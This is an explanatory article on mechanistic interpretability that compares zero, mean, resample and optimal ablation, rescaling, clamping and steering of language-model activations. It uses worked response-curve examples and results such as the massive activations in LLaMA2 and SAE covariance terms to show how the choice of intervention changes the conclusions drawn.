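# How the Form of an Activation Intervention Shapes Conclusions About Model Internals

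## What an activation intervention is and the forms it takes

An activation intervention is an edit to the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A researcher changes one of the network's internal vectors partway through a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the result with an unedited run. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers use it to find out what part of a network does, such as whether a language model relies on a certain component to pick the right name in a sentence, or whether a certain pattern of activity makes it refuse a request.

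The edit can set an activation vector to zero, replace it with the vector from another input, remove its component along one direction, or shift it along a direction. These are different experiments and can lead to different conclusions about the same part of the same model.

### Activations, components and features

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers per token position, which each layer updates in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update in essentially this form:

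h_next = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the attention block, a set of parallel attention heads that move information between token positions, and h′ is the stream after the attention output is added. MLP is a feed-forward block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are the network's components. An activation is any vector the network computes, either the stream at some layer or the output of one component.

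All of these updates are additions, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore subtract one component's output and leave the others in place at that depth. Later components receive the changed stream, however, so their outputs may change too.

The formula leaves out the normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before each block uses it. Barez and colleagues drop them because, for a fixed input, most of normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving only multiplication by a single number. An edit can change that number, though. If the edit makes the vector much longer, normalisation divides by a larger amount, which weakens everything else in the stream before it reaches the next block.

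A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction d in activation space, and the projection h·d measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers often find d by subtracting one average activation from another, such as the average over prompts a model answers from the average over prompts it refuses. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite counterexamples such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Networks may also represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. If so, feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and an edit along one also moves the vector slightly along others.

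A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without anyone having to name the property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

The SAE's encoder computes the strengths z, most of which are zero on any given token. Its decoder supplies the directions d and a constant b. The error term e is what the sum does not reproduce, and it can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e.

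### Why researchers edit activations at all

An older way to study activations is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Amnesic probing removes the information a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts how this method showed that a probe's performance need not correlate with the importance of the information to the task.

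Probes can decode information that has no causal effect on the output, and vice versa. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes read the count with high accuracy from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count there.

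SAE features have the same problem. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much the output changed when they removed it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They selected 39 SAE features for this task using a statistical importance score computed from unedited runs. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

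They picked this example after the fact, so it illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. The separate proof starts from the fact that natural inputs reveal a network's response only along the directions in which their activations vary. Two response functions could agree on all of those activations but have different slopes along a direction in which the activations don't vary. An edit along that direction would then have a different effect under each function, but no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs could distinguish the two functions. Gradients, which a researcher can compute when the model's weights are open, provide some of the missing information. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradient-based predictions got the sign right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a probe.

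### The forms of edit

Ablation replaces an activation with something that lacks the information under study. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the activation the model computes on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists activation patching, interchange intervention and causal tracing among the other names for resample ablation. Projection-out, or directional ablation, removes only an activation's component along one direction.

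Other edits strengthen or weaken a feature. Rescaling multiplies the feature's strength by a factor α, clamping sets it to a fixed value c for every input, and additive steering adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a coefficient α, to the activation.

The right-hand columns of the table show an example with an invented feature, which has a unit-length direction d and a strength z equal to the projection h·d. The average of z is 1 over the reference set, and its value is 2 on the other input.

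| Form | Formula | Change along d where z = 4 | Change along d where z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h → 0, or z → 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | h → mean of h, or z → mean of z | −3 | +1 |
| Resample ablation | h → h on another input, or z → z on another input | −2 | +2 |
| Projection-out | h → h − (h·d)d | −4 | 0 |
| Rescaling | z → αz (here α = 3) | +8 | 0 |
| Clamping | z → c (here c = 10) | +6 | +10 |
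| Additive steering | h → h + αv (here v = d, α = 5) | +5 | +5 |

Guo and colleagues write steering and ablation in one notation, h → h + Δ(h), where h is the activation and Δ is the edit. Δ is the same for every input in steering but depends on the input in all the other forms. Zeroing, projecting out and rescaling change nothing where the feature is absent, while mean ablation, though classed as a removal, adds a little of the feature there. The forms estimate different quantities, and some, perhaps including a clamp at 10, can push the activation outside anything natural text produces.

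With an SAE there is one more step, since the changed strength has to get back into the network. The obvious route is to encode h, change one z, decode, and continue the run with the reconstruction. But that also throws away e, so the output can shift even if the researcher changed no feature at all. Templeton and colleagues instead split the activation into reconstruction and error, altered one strength in the reconstruction, and left the error as it was. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

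h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

where z′ is the new strength. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the same rule to rescale features in an image model. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) the rule serves for resampling: one sentence's activation receives a group of feature values from another sentence and keeps its own remaining features and error.

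Setting z to zero thus subtracts zd from the stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that this tests what an active feature contributes downstream, and cannot test a claim about which inputs activate it. It also differs from projecting d out, although the table gives identical numbers for both. In a real SAE, z comes from an encoder with its own weights and threshold, and it is never negative. The projection h·d includes everything in h that points along d, including part of the error term and part of any other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to d, and projecting d out removes all of it.

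### Where the edit goes and how to measure its effect

Studies that share a formula can still differ in where they apply it. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position in the model's middle layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Activation Addition, an early steering method that takes its vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one position. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each direction at the last position of the prompt but adds it at all positions, and uses a random direction of the same size as a control. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) builds on directional ablation and edits every position across all layers. If one team removes a direction everywhere and another adds it at a single layer, their experiments differ in how much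 of the model they edit as well as in the sign of the edit.

Steering researchers often compute candidate vectors at many layers and positions and keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). An effect size from such a search is closer to a best case than to a typical one, unless the researchers measure it again on new prompts.

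The researcher also needs an output measure, a number M that summarises the output. The effect of the edit is M on the normal run minus M on the edited run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the researcher overwrites some of its activations with those from "The Louvre is in". M could be the probability of "Rome", but many researchers prefer the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

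This is partly because, apart from the final normalisation, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so the direct contributions of separate components add up in a logit difference but not in a probability. If only two answers were possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 would raise the probability of the first answer from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 5 to 6 would raise the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the same change in logit difference would look about fifty times smaller when measured as a probability. The logit difference also stays the same when an edit raises or lowers the logits of both cities equally, for example by making the model less likely to name a city at all.

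Comparing two tokens also has limitations. Suppose the difference between them is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. An edit to the second run that only destroys all information about the landmark could bring the difference to 0, which looks like half a recovery. The comparison also can't capture a writing style or a refusal that unfolds over several sentences, so researchers have to score whole responses for those.

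### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing the feature removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding the feature produces it. Ablation and projection-out test necessity. Steering, clamping at a high value, and patching in an activation from an input that has the feature test sufficiency.

The answers can differ because of the model's structure. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on components A and B. If C needs both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If C needs only one of them, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing A alone changes nothing. If ablating a feature has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it, since something else may carry the same information.

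"Sufficient" also has more than one meaning. Barez and colleagues use it for an isolation test, in which the researcher replaces everything outside a set of components and checks whether the behaviour survives. They also use it for an insertion test, in which the researcher places the set's activations into a run that lacks the behaviour. Steering is a looser form of insertion, because the added vector need not match any change the model would have made by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore uses a patch to test whether the model's own activation is sufficient at the chosen site, and separately tests whether the direction still works when steering is limited to the size of the natural change.

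Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance that an ablation destroys, 1 − M(edited)/M(original), with each M averaged over inputs. The formula doesn't specify whether to replace the ablated activation with zeros, a mean, or the values from another input, so one component can have several necessity scores in the same model on the same prompts. A feature can also seem to have no effect when a researcher removes it but a large effect when the researcher adds it. Some of these differences may reflect how the model works, as in the circuit where either component is sufficient, while others may reflect only the value the researcher chose to insert.

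## What each form measures, on one response curve

The forms are easiest to compare on a graph that plots the output measure against one feature's strength, for a single input with everything else held fixed. The strength is a (the encoder's z for an SAE feature, the projection h·d for a plain direction), and the response curve is f(a). An edit moves the feature from its original strength to a new one, and the researcher observes the difference in f between the two. The forms differ in the new strength they set.

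| Form | Change in the output | The same change if f is a straight line with slope s |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | f(0) − f(a) | −s·a |
| Mean ablation, with mean ā | f(ā) − f(a) | s·(ā − a) |
| Resample ablation | average of f(a′) − f(a) over donor values a′ | s·(ā − a) |
| Rescaling by α | f(αa) − f(a) | s·(α − 1)·a |
| Adding α | f(a + α) − f(a) | s·α |
| Clamping to c | f(c) − f(a) | s·(c − a) |

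Each change is the output of the edited run minus that of the normal run, so a removal that lowers the output gives a negative change. Projecting out a direction compares the same two points as zero ablation if a is the projection h·d. Zero ablation is rescaling with α = 0, and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses a single operator for both.

If the curve is a straight line, dividing the change in output by the change in strength gives the same slope s for every form of intervention, so one experiment could replace all the others. If the quotients differ, the curve bends, the feature interacts with other features, or the edit changed something besides a.

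### A worked example

Suppose f is 0 for strengths below 1, rises by 2 per unit from 1 to 4, and stays at 6 for higher strengths. The feature has strength 0 on 80% of inputs and strength 5 on the other 20%, so its mean is 1. All inputs share the same curve.

| Edit | Change where a = 5 | Change where a = 0 | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Mean ablation | −6 | 0 | −1.2 |
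| Resample ablation, on average | −4.8 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Halving | −3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Subtracting 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Doubling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding 2 | 0 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Clamping to 5 | 0 | +6 | +4.8 |

Taken alone, each of these results can lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion. Zero ablation at a = 5 removes all 6 points. The first and fifth units of strength contribute nothing to that total, but a researcher with only this result might conclude that each of the five units contributes 1.2. Mean ablation also removes 6, but only because the mean happens to lie at the foot of the slope. This agreement doesn't show that the replacement value is irrelevant. If the feature were present on 40% of inputs, the mean would be 2 and mean ablation would remove only 4.

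Resampling removes 4.8 of the 6 points on average. Four in five donors lack the feature, and resampling from them removes all 6 points, while resampling from the fifth, which has the feature, changes nothing. The average is therefore not evidence that a fifth of the output has some other source.

Halving the feature halves the output, as it would if the response were proportional, but this is a coincidence of the chosen factor. Cutting the strength by a fifth would do nothing, and cutting it by four fifths would reduce the output to zero. Subtracting 2 suggests a slope of 1, which is the average of a slope of 0 over the first unit and 2 over the second. A researcher who only doubled the feature, or only added 2, would conclude that it has no effect on the output.

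On inputs where a = 0, zero ablation and every rescaling leave the activation unchanged, so the output would stay the same for any curve. This result therefore can't show whether the feature plays a part in the output there. Adding 2 raises the output by 2, which makes the feature look like a weak influence, although adding 4 would have produced the full 6. Clamping to 5 does produce the full 6, which shows that the feature could drive the output on these inputs but not that it does, since it contributes nothing on an unedited run with a = 0.

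Dividing each effect by the change in strength can reveal the bend in the curve, but not reliably. At a = 5, the quotient is 1.2 for zero ablation, resampling, and halving, 1.5 for mean ablation, 1 for subtracting 2, and 0 for doubling and for adding 2. Three removals give 1.2 even though the curve never has that slope, so agreement between several kinds of removal is weak evidence that a response is linear. An edit that increases the strength gives stronger evidence.

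The average of 0 for resampling in the last column can also mislead. Donors and recipients come from the same pool, so the changes would average to 0 over all inputs for any curve that the inputs share. Researchers who resample have to look at a chosen class of inputs or average the absolute changes, which gives 1.92 here.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, limits claims of necessity and sufficiency to the inputs and context of the experiment. In the example, whether the feature counts as sufficient also depends on how much of it the researcher adds. At a = 0, adding 1 produces no response and adding 4 produces the full response.

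### Real ablations on a common axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out where ordinary ablations land in real models. Four instruction-tuned models judged whether statements were true, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. One or two neurons in each model accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The position of such a neuron is its dose λ, which is +1 at its own value on the statement, −1 at its value on the partner, and 0 halfway between. Replacing the neuron's value with v gives

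λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the value on the partner minus the value on the statement itself.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m is 2, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. The researcher meant to delete the neuron's signal, but on the true statement this moves the neuron 1.5 times as far as swapping in its value from the false statement would. Zero ablation deletes the difference between true and false only if the midpoint is zero.

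Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 when the reference set is balanced between true and false statements. The dose for a single pair can be far from 0 because the formula divides by Δ. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 where the two values were close together. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives a dose of roughly +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which is a full swap, with about equal probability. In all three methods, the data determine the dose, which differs from pair to pair.

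This matters because responses are not linear throughout. The contributions of most later components to the verdict changed almost in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1, but levelled off beyond a full swap. Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore give different results simply because one stays on the sloping part of the curve and the other goes past it.

### When one curve is not enough

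The curve f describes one input, and the same feature can have a different curve on another. For example, if the output were a times b, where b is the strength of a second feature, removing a would change the output a lot when b is high and not at all when b is 0.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much this matters for attention heads. They put a head's activation from an altered prompt into the normal run, and also put its normal activation into the run on the altered prompt. The head travels between the same two values both times, but the rest of the network is in a different state. If the rest of the network responds linearly, the two experiments give effects of the same size. Otherwise the gap between them is

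Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

where Y is the output, a and a′ here stand for the normal and the altered prompt, and M(·) is the head's activation on the prompt in brackets. Y(a, M(a′)), for example, is the output on the normal prompt with the head's activation from the altered one. The gap can be no larger than the product of three things: how far the head's output moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses the head moves, and how sharply the output curves in between.

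Small prompt changes should therefore produce small gaps, and they did. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the two experiments ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On a task in GPT-2 medium where the model must pick the right name and the prompts are less similar, the correlation was 0.15.

Redundancy is also an interaction. A feature's response curve can be nearly flat while another feature supplies the same information, which is why *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, tests features by steering instead of ablation.

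An edit can also change more than a, through normalisation or overlapping feature directions, and these side effects are harder to see. If the output falls as steering gets stronger, f itself may turn down at high strengths, or the edit may have damaged an unrelated part of the computation. Adding a random vector of the same length helps distinguish these explanations, since it causes some of the same damage without changing a much.

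### Very small edits

For a small enough edit, only the slope of the curve at the feature's current strength matters. This slope is the gradient, g. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives g for every feature on a given input.

Adding a small amount ε to the strength changes the output by about ε·g. Writing E[·] for an average over inputs, the average change is

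adding ε: ε·E[g]

Rescaling by 1 + ε moves the strength from a to a + εa. The size of the edit is now εa, so the average change is

rescaling by 1 + ε: ε·E[a·g] = ε·(E[a]·E[g] + cov(a, g))

Adding gives every input the same weight. Rescaling weights each input by how strongly the feature is present, so inputs without the feature get zero weight. The covariance is positive if the output is more sensitive to the feature on inputs where the feature is strong, and negative if it is less sensitive there.

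The two measurements can have opposite signs. Suppose the feature again has strength 0 on 80% of inputs and 5 on the rest, but the slope is +1 where the feature is absent and −1 where it is present, as on a curve that rises and then falls. Then E[g] is 0.6 and E[a·g] is −1. On average, adding a little of the feature raises the output, while amplifying it a little lowers the output. Both measurements are correct, so whether the feature appears to promote the behaviour depends on which intervention the researcher uses.

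Economists and statisticians make similar distinctions about policies. *Incremental Causal Effects* (Rothenhäusler and Yu, 2019) uses an average slope to estimate the effect of raising taxes slightly across a whole population. Data near the present tax levels are enough for this, but not for estimating the effect of moving everyone from one fixed level to another. *Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (2021) allows weights in the average. A weight of 1 for everyone corresponds to adding, and a weight of *a* to rescaling.

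One can also extend the slope in a straight line to predict a full ablation. Zero ablation is an edit of size −a, which gives

zero ablation, extrapolated: −E[a·g] = −E[a]·E[g] − cov(a, g)

Mean ablation changes a by E[a] − a. When the effect is averaged over the reference set, the first term cancels and only −cov(a, g) remains. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, describes the corresponding split in the edit: zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

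The extrapolation fails on the first worked example because the curve is flat at both strength 0 and strength 5. This makes g 0 on every input, so all of these formulas predict no effect, although zero ablation removes 6 points wherever the feature is present. This is the saturation problem, known from gradient-based methods for explaining a network's predictions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates it with a function that rises to 1 and then stays there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the smooth curve 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Averaging the slope over the path from x = 0 to x = 1 recovers the full difference.

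On a curve that gets steeper, extrapolating from the slope overstates the effect instead. Guo and colleagues include the case f(a) = a²/4, with a equal to 0 or 2 equally often. The slopes at these two values are 0 and 1, so the extrapolated average effect of zero ablation is −1. Half of this comes from the product of the average activation and average slope, and half from the covariance between activation and slope. The actual average effect is −0.5.

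### The two terms in language models

Their paper on SAE feature discovery scores makes the distinction between the forms precise. It defines the intervention attribution of an edit as

E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

where H is the activation, Δ(H) the edit, F the output and ∇F its gradient. This is the average change the edit would cause if F were linear around each input. Steering applies the same Δ everywhere, so there is no covariance. For zero ablation of an SAE feature the attribution splits into a mean term, −E[z]·E[g], and a covariance term, −cov(z, g), each summed over token positions.

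Guo and colleagues estimated both terms in four models, each with an SAE at one layer, on tasks such as naming capitals, choosing the right name in a sentence and subtracting two-digit numbers. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task. They compared prompts only with others that had the same answer and the same length in tokens, because differences between answers would otherwise outweigh all other differences. They also zeroed features one at a time and compared the actual change in output on each prompt with three predictions: one from the prompt's own gradient, which includes the covariance; one from the average gradient of similar prompts, which omits it; and one from a linear probe.

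| Model | Covariance term larger than mean term | Covariance term reverses the sign | Prediction error with covariance | Prediction error without | Prediction error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 26% | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 17% | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 18% | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 4% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.308 |

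The percentages are shares of the feature–task pairs selected using a statistical importance score (23 pairs for Llama and 457 for Gemma-2-9B). The errors are average absolute differences between the predicted and real changes.

The covariance can be so large because SAE features are rarely active. The ratio of the covariance to the mean term is the correlation between strength and slope, times the relative spread (standard deviation divided by average) of the strengths, times the relative spread of the slopes. If a feature has one fixed strength on 1% of inputs and is inactive on the rest, the relative spread of its strengths is about 10, so even a modest correlation can make the covariance the larger term.

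These shares are probably not typical of SAE features. The covariance term was statistically distinguishable from zero for 24 of 46 pairs in GPT-2, but for only 58 of 447 in Gemma-2-9B. In a different selection, limited to features active at the last token position on at least a tenth of prompts, the covariance term exceeded the mean term in only 3–4% of cases in the Gemma models. Including it also improved accuracy only slightly there, though the gain was positive in all four models.

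Much of the probe's error arose simply because it read only the last token position. Over a third of the features with a non-negligible attribution were never active there, so the probe predicted no change from removing them. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem but still tended to overstate the attribution. The gradient predictions had the right sign over 90% of the time but were less reliable about size. Within a task, they correlated with the real effects at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but at 0.60 and 0.57 in the Gemma models.

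For steering, the gradient predicted the effect of small steps almost exactly. Guo and colleagues moved each of 380 features by a quarter of its standard deviation in both directions, and the median ratio of the measured slope to the predicted one was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. This mainly confirms that the step was small, since the probability of the answer typically changed by less than a tenth of a percent. For a second set of features, they used a step equal to the feature's highest observed activation. The measured slope then differed from the prediction by more than half in 4–24% of cases, depending on the model, and in 65–74% when the step was five times larger.

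The error comes from curvature, and the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied gradient estimates of resample ablation, where δ is the difference between the donor's activation and the original. The exact effect is

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives, which records how g changes as the activation moves. A gradient estimate keeps only the first term. One could try to correct it with the curvature of the edited neuron's own activation function, but the curvature of the full downstream computation was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Using the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction at all.

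The resulting errors were large enough to change conclusions. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of real effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2, already known to help choose the right name, ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by the gradient estimate. Zhang and Wang reduced the error on that task from 18% to 3% by computing the second term at five points along the path. On factual recall in the small model Pythia-410M, the same correction reduced the error only from 69% to 64%. Averaging the gradient over ten points did no better there. That method must recover the whole effect with enough points, so ten was presumably too few.

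Which feature a researcher should choose to edit therefore depends on the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues compared feature rankings in 28 combinations of model and task. With steps of one standard deviation, the feature with the largest gradient also had the largest response per unit of steering in all 28. This held in 16 combinations when the steps equaled the highest observed activation, and in 5 when they were five times that size. Picking a feature at random would succeed in about 3.

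## Setting activations to a constant: zero, mean and optimal ablation

Zero ablation and mean ablation both replace an activation with one fixed value on every input, so the component no longer carries information about the input. The choice of value still matters because later layers still use it, and some constants disrupt their computation far more than others.

Training fits the weights of later layers to the values a component normally produces. If one coordinate of its output always lies near 50, zero is as unusual an input to those layers as 100. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use zero ablation for their main experiments but call zero arbitrary and see no reason to expect it to be a neutral state.

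In some cases, however, zero is a normal value for an activation. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so zeroing it gives it its most common value. Zeros are also common in a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that zero ablation would be more accurate in such a network. But dropout also encourages redundant computation, which makes behaviour harder to locate.

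Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation keeps a component's average output μ and removes only the variation around it. This also removes any correlation between the component and the rest of the network. Suppose two heads both encode in the residual stream whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If a researcher sets the first head to its mean, then on a plural sentence it writes something between "singular" and "plural" while the second head still writes "plural", a combination that may never occur on natural text. The mean can also be a value the component never takes. For example, a neuron that is +2 for plurals and −2 for singulars has a mean of 0 if both are equally common.

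How much the choice matters depends on the size of μ relative to the standard deviation σ. If the output changes in a straight line with slope s as the activation changes, the average squared change in output is

zero ablation: s²·(σ² + μ²)

mean ablation: s²·σ²

Zero ablation then has 1 + (μ/σ)² times the effect of mean ablation. This factor is close to 1 when μ is small relative to σ, and it grows without limit as |μ|/σ increases.

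### Massive activations

The most extreme known case involves a few activations in large language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B on short sentences. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer were enormous. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These four were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

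These values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15, so zero is 88 standard deviations away. An activation of median size in the 7B model had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. By the formula above, zero ablation should have about 1.4 times the effect of mean ablation for this activation, compared with about 330 times for the largest one.

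Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the run continue as usual. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity (WikiText) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
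| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these questions, so zeroing four activations in the 7B model, or two in the 13B model, removed each model's ability to answer them. Setting the same activations to their means changed perplexity by at most 0.02 on any of three text collections.

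As a control, zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations caused no loss of performance, so the model doesn't break when just any four activations are zeroed. But the control changed each activation by only about 0.2, whereas zeroing the largest massive activation changed it by more than 2,500. The control therefore can't show whether the damage came from which activations were zeroed or from the size of the change. The mean-ablation result is more informative because it shows that the model needs large values in these places but doesn't use their variation.

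Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. They also found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting from the layer after these activations appear. Zeroing the activations therefore probably disrupts attention in most of the network.

The mean has to come from the right tokens. In a 4,096-token sequence, almost every token has an ordinary value in the two special coordinates, so an average over all positions would be only about 1. Replacing 2,600 with 1 is almost the same as replacing it with zero. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the experiment on more model families and uses separate means for massive activations at starting tokens and at other tokens.

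### The least disruptive constant

Nothing guarantees that the mean is the constant that disturbs a network least. Li and Janson search for that constant directly. They score each candidate value a by the loss

Δ(a) = E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the model's output on input X, M(X; a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The optimal constant a\* is the one with the smallest Δ, and Δ(a\*) is their measure of the component's importance. There is no formula for a\*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Since the search may stop short of the true minimum, the measured importance is an upper bound.

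They call this choice canonical, "in a certain sense", because it measures the best the model could do on a task without the component, where "without" means that the replacement must be independent of the input. Any such method draws a constant from some distribution, and zero and mean ablation draw the same one every time. The method's expected loss is the average of Δ(a) over those draws, which can't be lower than the minimum of Δ(a). Optimal ablation therefore never gives a higher importance than zero, mean or resample ablation, provided the search finds a\*.

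In the earlier worked example, the output rises from 0 at strength 1 to 6 at strength 4, and a fifth of inputs have the feature at strength 5. The methods compare as follows when the loss is the average squared change in output.

| Replacement value | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 7.20 |
| 1 (mean ablation) | 0 | 7.20 |
| 1.6 (optimal ablation) | 1.2 | 5.76 |
| drawn from the data (resample ablation) | 0 or 6 | 11.52 |

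The average strength, 1, produces an output of 0, but the average output on unedited runs is 1.2, which a strength of 1.6 produces. When the response is curved, the mean activation need not produce the mean output.

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can hurt performance by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed activation may make the model respond as though it had received a different input, or it may be inconsistent with other activations and produce a state that never arose in training. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above Δ(a\*) to spoofing.

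They measured this excess for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. Each prompt describes two people going somewhere and one giving the other an object, and the model must name the recipient. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. If they are right about spoofing, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect and almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect on this task came from the inserted value.

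The choice of constant also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one they got by replacing activations with ones from the same prompts but with different names, which leaves most of the context intact. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

One weakness of optimal ablation is that its constant, though independent of the input, is fitted to the task. The constant could therefore help the model in ways the original component never did, for example by favouring names over other words. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many unused mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

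Li and Janson's results on circuits can be read in two ways. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is supposed to perform a task by itself, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for the naming task by hand. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the handmade one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson infer that the handmade circuit contained the right parts, but spoofing from the ablated parts had made it look poor. Well-chosen constants may also make up for parts the circuit lacks.

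An optimal-ablation score measures how much the model depends on a component's response to the input, not on any constant contribution the component makes. A low score therefore also doesn't mean that the model would work without the component's output. Massive activations, for example, would score close to zero, since setting them to their means already leaves performance intact.

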